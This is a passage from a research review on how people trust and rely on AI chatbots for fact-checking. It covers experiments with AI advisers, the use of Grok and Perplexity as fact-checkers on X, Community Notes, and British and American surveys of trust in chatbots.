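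On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows how often people switched to its answer on that last question.

| Last question, and adviser | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
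| one they were unsure of, AI (experiment 1) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| one they were unsure of, AI (experiment 2) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| one they were sure of and had right, AI (experiment 3) | yes | 67% | | 21% |
| one they were sure of and had right, AI (experiment 3) | no | 38% | | 48% |
| one they were sure of, AI (experiment 4) | yes | 90% | 55% | |
| one they were sure of, human (experiment 4) | yes | 51% | 45% | |

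When people got feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for the effect of feedback because it randomly assigned its 420 participants to get feedback or not.

All four percentages from experiment 3 measure overreliance, since everyone began the last question with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Feedback made people less likely to follow the bad adviser, but more likely to follow the good adviser when it made its one error. Among people who had learned from feedback that the good adviser was always right, 67% gave up a right answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser and no feedback.

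The feedback gave people good reason to switch to the adviser's answer. After four right answers out of four, a cautious person might expect the adviser to be right about five times in six. People had also learned that their own confident answers were unreliable, because the researchers had picked two that were right and two that were wrong. Users can rely on a track record to decide which chatbot to believe, but not to identify a good chatbot's wrong answers.

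People who got no feedback still noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of experiment 3, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it on the fifth question. In experiment 1, participants who did get feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% then took its answer on a question they were unsure about.

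Reliance on the AI was high from the start. In experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. A good record did not consistently raise reliance above its initial level, but errors lowered it. If this holds outside the laboratory, new users start out trusting a chatbot a great deal and trust it less only after learning of its failures. However, the experiments were short, and most participants were undergraduates who had no financial stake in their answers. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether the results would extend to politics, where people hold views tied to their identity.

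### Human advisers and the pull of the truth

Across all conversations in experiment 4, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A good record helped only the AI. But the human advisers were other participants, who often knew no more than the person they were advising. Even when assigned the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would prefer a chatbot to an expert.

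Arguing for the truth gave the AI a limited advantage. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last questions from the four experiments, leaving out cases where the adviser's record could explain the result. The AI persuaded 81% of people when it was arguing for the truth and 71% when it was not. The estimated advantage was about 1 point among people who had been 50% sure of their answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% sure. Confident people were hard to persuade when they were right, but the AI persuaded those who were wrong nearly as often as it persuaded unsure people.

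Part of the advantage came from GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoning a false position mid-argument. Excluding those conversations leaves the overall gap just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remains. Confidence may protect the truth less well in politics, because partisans can be sure of a claim just from hearing their own side repeat it.

### Four weeks with a fact-checking chatbot

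*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT Media Lab study with three sessions two weeks apart. Of 105 recruits, 67 finished and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. The items covered elections, protests and court cases as well as disasters and health.

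The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When people judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the loss was on fake items, while accuracy on real items held steady, so people had become worse at telling the two apart. If they had only become more trusting, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

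The unaided judgements at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because people made them two weeks after their last conversation. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore gives little evidence that the chatbot taught people to spot fakes, but it doesn't show that their skills declined between sessions.

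The larger drop after each conversation is also hard to interpret. People may have come to depend on the chatbot, or they may have been tired and bored by the third session. No comparison group did the same tasks without a chatbot, and each person judged only four new items per session, so harder fakes in the last week could also have contributed. The study, with 67 people and 49 items in all, is enough to justify a larger trial with a control group but too limited to support a warning that chatbots make people gullible.

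The study also can't show whether people learn when to doubt an AI, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged in an earlier test. Participants would rarely have seen it make a mistake, and agreeing with it was nearly always the right choice. Eighteen people began sceptical of the chatbot and by the end credited it with teaching them to judge news, but the group's unaided scores did not improve.

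A different style of conversation might teach people more. Rani and colleagues found that people were better at spotting fakes on their own when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, though they did slightly worse while it was helping them. This finding is tentative because the researchers compared many conversational strategies and did not assign any of them at random.

### Telling users how accurate the AI is

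Telling users how often an AI is right could save them from having to learn it through experience. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this on a nonpolitical task. In their experiment, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's assessment, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. About half had read that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time. Participants were not told the correct answers during the experiment.

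| | True rate | Average belief, told the accuracy | Average belief, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right overall | 76% | 68% | 67% |
| AI right when it says "over 21" | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| AI right when it says "under 21" | 80% | 62% | 58% |

Only the difference for "over 21" was statistically significant. The averages understate the effect somewhat, because people who hadn't been told made errors in both directions that partly cancelled out. People typically misjudged overall accuracy by 18 points without the information and 14 with it. But the information barely changed how people revised their estimates. Final judgements were right 66% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, while the AI alone was right 76% of the time.

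One reason may be that the uninformed group's average guess was already fairly close. But in the experiment with a false claim about gun ownership, people responded differently to a fact-checker described as 67% accurate than to one described as 97% accurate. An accuracy figure may matter most when it is far from what users assume.

The format may also have confused people. Alongside each recommendation, they read that the AI was right about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. To judge an "under 21" recommendation, they needed to know how often the AI was right when it said someone was under 21. That figure was 80%, but people who had just read "70%" estimated it at 62%.

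Even when people do get feedback, it may not change how much they trust the AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change.

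Leaving an estimate unchanged is partly reasonable. Someone whose estimate of 70% rests on the equivalent of ten earlier answers should raise it to 73% after one success, a change that rounding could hide, and lower it to 64% after a failure. But the people who never changed their estimate ended about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with about 21 points for those who changed it at least once. People changed their estimates more often after a surprising result, so they have a fair chance of noticing a rare error if someone points it out.

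### When partisans reject the referee

In these experiments, feedback came within seconds from a source that nobody had reason to dispute. A few political questions allow similar feedback. A voter can look up a registration deadline, and last month's unemployment rate has an official figure. But evidence on whether immigration causes citizens to lose jobs has built up over decades, and no single result shows a user whether the chatbot was right.

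Even when a fact-checker has ruled on a claim, users may reject the ruling. According to Pew figures reported by Ad Fontes Media (2025), 47% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans trust the Associated Press, a news agency that also checks facts. A Republican who learns that the agency agrees with the chatbot may decide that both are biased.

When no accepted authority can check a chatbot's answers, people can still compare them with what they already believe. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people who got no feedback judged advisers this way, giving most weight to agreement on answers they felt sure of. In a dot-counting task, this method worked well as long as the adviser's errors were independent of their own, but it misled them when they and the adviser shared a bias. Jones and colleagues had prevented this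 method from working by making half of people's confident answers wrong, which may be why their participants learned so little without feedback.

Shared bias is normal in politics. Suppose a user is right about 60% of disputed claims. A chatbot that is right about 80% of them, and whose errors are independent of the user's, will agree with the user 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A chatbot that echoes the user will agree 100% of the time but be right only 60% of the time. A user who judges chatbots by agreement will therefore prefer the less accurate one, and more experience will strengthen that preference.

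In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) show mathematically that even a small bias in people's reasoning can distort which sources they trust. The people in their model never observe the truth. They judge sources by how well reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe is unbiased. If their reasoning has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, even a perfectly accurate source will have a correlation of only 0.2 with their reasoning. If their reasoning also has a correlation of 0.1 with their party's line, a source that only repeats that line will seem half as accurate as the perfect one, even when the line is unrelated to the truth. Reading sources from both sides doesn't necessarily help, because people apply the same faulty test to each.

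The model assumes that people would learn correctly if they could see the truth, which may be too optimistic. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants could learn other people's political views and how skilled those people were at an unrelated task. Participants sought help with the task from people who shared their politics, even when others were more accurate. Partisans might similarly overlook the good record of a chatbot they associate with the other side.

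### Practice questions and published error rates

Developers could give users practice by showing them a chatbot's right and wrong answers about claims whose truth is known, then revealing which answers were right. In the closest test of this, *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in a moving display. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

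With an overconfident AI, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They had learned what the AI's errors looked like, so they could better tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which a track record alone wouldn't have let them do. They did almost as well with an underconfident AI. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

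The method depends on right and wrong answers looking different. Li and Steyvers made the confidence figures so informative that an ideal judge would have been correct 97% of the time. A chatbot's political errors often sound like its correct answers. Their AI was also wrong half the time, which gave people plenty of errors to learn from. Practice with that many errors could make users too suspicious of a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, but a realistic set of 20 answers would contain only about two errors to learn from. A set that small would also be a poor guide to overall accuracy, since a chatbot that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of making at most two errors in 20 answers.

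Published error rates by topic avoid that problem because auditors can pool thousands of answers. No published experiment seems to have tested either these rates or practice questions with a chatbot on contested political facts. In a fair test, people would practice on claims where the sources each party prefers agree on the answer. Weeks later, researchers would measure whether those people accept right answers and reject wrong ones on claims that divide the parties.

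The face experiment suggests stating the rate for each verdict, such as how often a claim is false when the chatbot says "false". But that rate depends on what share of the claims users ask about are false. Suppose a chatbot says "false" for 85% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If half of the claims users ask about are false, a "false" verdict is correct 89% of the time. If only one in five is false, it is correct 68% of the time. An auditor who tested mostly well-known falsehoods would therefore publish a figure too reassuring for someone who mostly asks about true claims.

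## Usage records and surveys

A chatbot's "false" verdicts are more likely to be right when a larger share of the claims people ask about are false. Experiments can't measure this share because researchers choose the claims, but records of real requests suggest that people ask about true claims roughly as often as false ones. In surveys, most people report only moderate trust in AI answers, although participants in experiments accepted such answers readily. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what people ask chatbots and what they say about them in general, but little about what users believe after they receive an answer.

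### Who asks Grok and Perplexity

On X, anyone can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post to ask whether it is true, and the bot replies publicly. Renault and colleagues collected English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025. The latest version of their paper includes 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a study of more recent requests. In an earlier version, fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most were about politics, economics and current events.

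People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. This matches a laboratory experiment by He and colleagues, in which most liberals and most conservatives picked the bot aligned with their own politics.

Knowing that a fact-check came from Grok divided Democrats and Republicans in the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, and on X the bot's name is always visible. But most people who would distrust Grok presumably don't ask it anything, so those who do ask probably accept its answers, right and wrong, more readily than a random sample of Americans would.

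Members of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Many Republicans were asking about posts from their own side, where a fact-check can correct the most. That is encouraging if they wanted to know the answer, but some may have wanted support in an argument. Republicans' posts may also have been checked more often because people see more of them on X.

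### What "correct" means when fact-checkers disagree

Three professional fact-checkers, hired for the study, rated 188 of the posts. The verdicts of Grok-3, the model then current, agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. (In the earlier version, with 100 posts, the public bot had trailed further behind.)

Even a bot that was never wrong would have scored well below 100% on this test. Suppose each post is either true or false, and each fact-checker independently gets it right with probability q. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.593, which makes q about 0.72. A perfect bot would then agree with a fact-checker only 72% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% would mean that it was right on about 68% of the posts. If there are also intermediate ratings, and two fact-checkers who are both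 wrong never choose the same one, a perfect bot would agree with a fact-checker 77% of the time, and Grok would be right on about 75% of the posts. Readers told that Grok was "58% accurate" would therefore underestimate its accuracy and probably overestimate that of the fact-checkers.

Both calculations assume that every post has one right rating, which is doubtful for contested posts. Two careful people can agree on every fact in a post about crime figures and still disagree over whether a missing year makes it "false" or merely "misleading". The two bots' ratings suggest that many disagreements are like this. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and opposite ratings of "true" and "false" to only 13.6%. Their ratings of the remaining third differed by degree.

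For posts like these, researchers can't cleanly classify users' responses as overreliance or underreliance, because the correct answer depends on which fact-checker they consult. They could score reliance only on posts where all the fact-checkers agree. On the rest, they could test whether users learned the underlying facts and noticed what was still in dispute. Political claims in general may be less ambiguous than these posts, since people may ask about a post because it is ambiguous.

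Some of the bots' mistakes are factual errors, not judgement calls. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verifications during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). The public bot may also be less accurate than the model behind it. In the earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. An audit that uses Grok's programming interface could therefore overstate the bot's accuracy on X.

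### Small audiences and few second opinions

The bots' replies are public, but most get few views. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, Grok's first months as a public bot on X. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. About 18% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, 37% asked for other information, and the rest included debates, jokes and requests for pictures. Politics came up in 38% of exchanges.

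Few people who asked Grok to verify a post could have compared its answer with a human one. X's main system for correcting posts is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes and X displays those that contributors with differing rating histories find helpful. About 10% of the posts that people asked Grok to verify ever received a note, and 2.2% received one that X displayed. Displayed notes appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, whereas people typically asked for verification after six hours and Grok replied within minutes. In the more recent data, Wack and Warren found that only 55 of 29,294 posts already displayed a note when someone first asked Grok about them.

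Grok's answers also gave readers little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Most people asking Grok therefore didn't see sources, the display with the best record, which helped people reject wrong answers in the trivia experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

These conditions make it hard to learn when to trust the bot. In experiments, people adjusted their trust when someone promptly told them the right answer, but that rarely happens on X. Most users may also ask too rarely to learn much. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their data had prompted Grok only once, but that figure surely overstates how many people try it once and leave, because the data were only a sample of exchanges. Counts by Renault and colleagues imply some 22 million interactions with the two bots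 in about seven months. If the sample caught 2% of exchanges, someone who had prompted Grok ten times would nearly always appear in it once or not at all.

Grok may also be displacing Community Notes, the human alternative. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the trend before it. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in new notes, but their data can't show that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, but comparing posts would miss the effect of volunteers leaving the programme altogether.

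### The shortage of "true" verdicts

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok whether something was true or correct, or told it to fact-check a post. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. For posts about politics and government, the share was 52.0%. Another fifth of the posts with an answer got a mixed verdict. Human systems that choose what to check produce a very different mix of verdicts.

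| Source of verdicts | Share that confirm the claim |
|---|---|
| Grok, on posts people asked about | 51.4% |
| Community Notes written on those posts | 27.3% |
| Community Notes displayed on those posts | 0% |
| 39 fact-checking organisations, 1995–2025 | 8% |

X's software does not display notes confirming that a post is not misleading, so none appeared. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than they did critical notes on the same posts. Among the fact-checking organisations, the share of "true" verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, is an exception, with a share of 73.7%.

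The 51.4% figure depends on how accurately Grok labelled the posts. If Grok labelled 30% of false posts true but only 10% of true posts false, the real share of true posts would be about 36%. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity label a sample of the posts, its labels matched 84% of Grok's "true" labels and 80% of its "false" ones. This shows no sign of a strong lean towards either label, though both bots could lean the same way. Even at 36%, people question many more true posts than fact-checkers' output would suggest.

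Fact-checkers have good reasons to concentrate on falsehoods, but their readers can wrongly conclude that nearly all questioned claims are false. Suppose a reader who has seen 8% of fact-checks end in "true" asks a chatbot about a questioned claim, and the chatbot's answer of "true" should multiply the odds that the claim is true by six. The reader correctly updates from 8% to 34%, but still thinks the claim is probably false because the 8% came from a sample that fact-checkers selected for its falsehoods. A reader who knew that about half of questioned claims are true would end at 86%.

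Evidence is mixed on whether efforts to counter misinformation also make people doubt accurate information. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims but also made accurate information less credible. They also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The outcome may depend on whether people assume that items without warnings have been checked.

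Their own survey is some evidence against the idea that people have learned to expect falsehoods. In late September 2026, 1,000 American adults read that people use Grok to check claims, then answered "for what fraction do you think Grok responds that the claim was 'true'?" The median answer was the 45% to 54% band, which was correct. But that was also the middle of the seven options, which people often choose when they don't know the answer.

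In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks helped most when they confirmed true claims, and a chatbot that answers whatever people ask can provide those confirmations. But audits that use only false or misleading claims, as de la Fuente and colleagues did with their leading questions, cover only about half of what people on X seem to ask.

### Trust by topic in Britain

Surveys reach people who never post on X. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Participants rated how much they trusted information from chatbots and five other sources on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

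| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Each person answered for only two topics, so each row represents about 670 people, and the gap between elections and health could be due to chance. "Elections" is also a broad label. A person who trusts a chatbot to give the date of the vote may not trust it on whether the vote was fair.

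People trusted chatbots for election information more than newspapers and television, but less than experts, search engines, or friends and family. This complicates the usual advice to check a chatbot against a reputable outlet, since some users would believe the chatbot if the two disagreed.

Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds that someone trusted chatbots were between 3.3 and 4.5 times as high for people who used them at least weekly as for everyone else, depending on the topic. For elections, odds ratios in that range imply that roughly 73% of regular users and 41% of other people trusted chatbots at least somewhat, so regular users were less than twice as likely to trust them. Older people and people further to the right were slightly more trusting on elections.

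The survey can't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use. The experiments favour the second explanation, since people relied heavily on an AI from the start and a good record did not consistently make them rely on it more. But daily life differs from those experiments because people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets and recipes soon find out whether it was right, and they may carry the resulting confidence over to questions about elections, where they get no such feedback.

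Overall trust was probably higher in Enock and Margetts's sample than it is in Britain as a whole. They recruited people through an online platform, and 92.7% of participants had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC found that 58% of the public had used one and that 35% did so at least weekly. If the sample had the same share of weekly users as the Ipsos study, and trust within each group stayed the same, the figure for elections would fall from 63% to about 52%.

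### Chatbots as a source of news in America

The most recent American figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults, conducted from 24 to 30 August 2026. According to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026), 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never do. In February, when Pew asked what people use chatbots for, 13% said getting news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Even fewer, 8% of adults, were asking chatbots about the midterms, and most of them had asked about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The audits that tested registration rules and deadlines therefore covered only part of what voters wanted to know.

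Far more people encounter AI answers without asking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Of those who have seen them, 58% trust the information at least some, up from 53% in 2025. The summaries also make it harder to interpret the British finding that people trust search engines more than chatbots, because a model now often writes a search engine's first answer.

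Only 29% of people who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, while 36% find it difficult and 34% are not sure, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 24% thought it was easy. Haner also reports that 57% say they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate.

The share of people who report having seen an inaccuracy does not measure how well people spot errors. A partisan who rejects a correct but unwelcome answer will report an inaccuracy, while someone who believes every error will report none. If one news answer in five has a major accuracy problem, as the European broadcasters found in 2025, a person who reads ten answers has about a 90% chance of encountering at least one such problem. Some of the 43% who did not report an inaccuracy may seldom read news from chatbots,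 but some are probably missing errors.

### Moderate trust and ready acceptance

These survey answers seem to clash with the experiments. Few people in Britain say they trust chatbots "very much" on elections. Yet in the study by He and colleagues, a chatbot's verdict on a true headline typically moved people's trust in that headline by about one step on a five-point scale, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

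Ready acceptance of AI answers conflicts less with lukewarm trust than it seems to, because moderate trust can justify a large change of mind in someone with no firm view. If such a person thinks a chatbot is right 70% of the time, their confidence in a claim should go from 50% to 70% after the chatbot says "true". A partisan who trusts the chatbot equally but starts at 10% should rise only to 21%. Ready acceptance among people with firm views would therefore be a sign of overconfidence in the AI.

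In surveys, fewer than half of people who get news from chatbots say it is easy to tell right answers from wrong ones, and most participants in experiments were not good at it. Users' doubts about their own judgement therefore seem well founded, but doubt alone isn't enough to identify which answers to reject.

Surveys and usage records conflict most clearly on whether users check AI answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey, chatbot users said they often searched online or looked at sources. But Lieb (2025) reports in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that, in browsing records from March 2025, Google users clicked on fewer links when an AI summary appeared. The records deserve more weight here because people tend to overstate their good habits. However, most searches don't involve a contested fact, and browsing records can miss a check that someone makes later or on another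 device.

Experiments also make people consult the AI, whereas most Americans never get news from a chatbot. The measured effects therefore apply to people who ask and can't be generalized to the whole population. In the British survey, by contrast, participants rated chatbots on elections whether or not they had ever asked one about an election, so many were predicting their trust instead of reporting it.

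Records from X come closest to real use, but they don't show what anyone believed. Wack and Warren classed 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and a person who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent may already be sure of the answer. Even when a request is sincere, the records don't show whether the person accepted the reply. To find out, researchers would have to recruit users in advance, ask what they believe when they tag Grok, and ask again after it answers. Grok typically replies within about a minute, so the first question would have to appear almost immediately, perhaps through a browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used to record which pages people opened.
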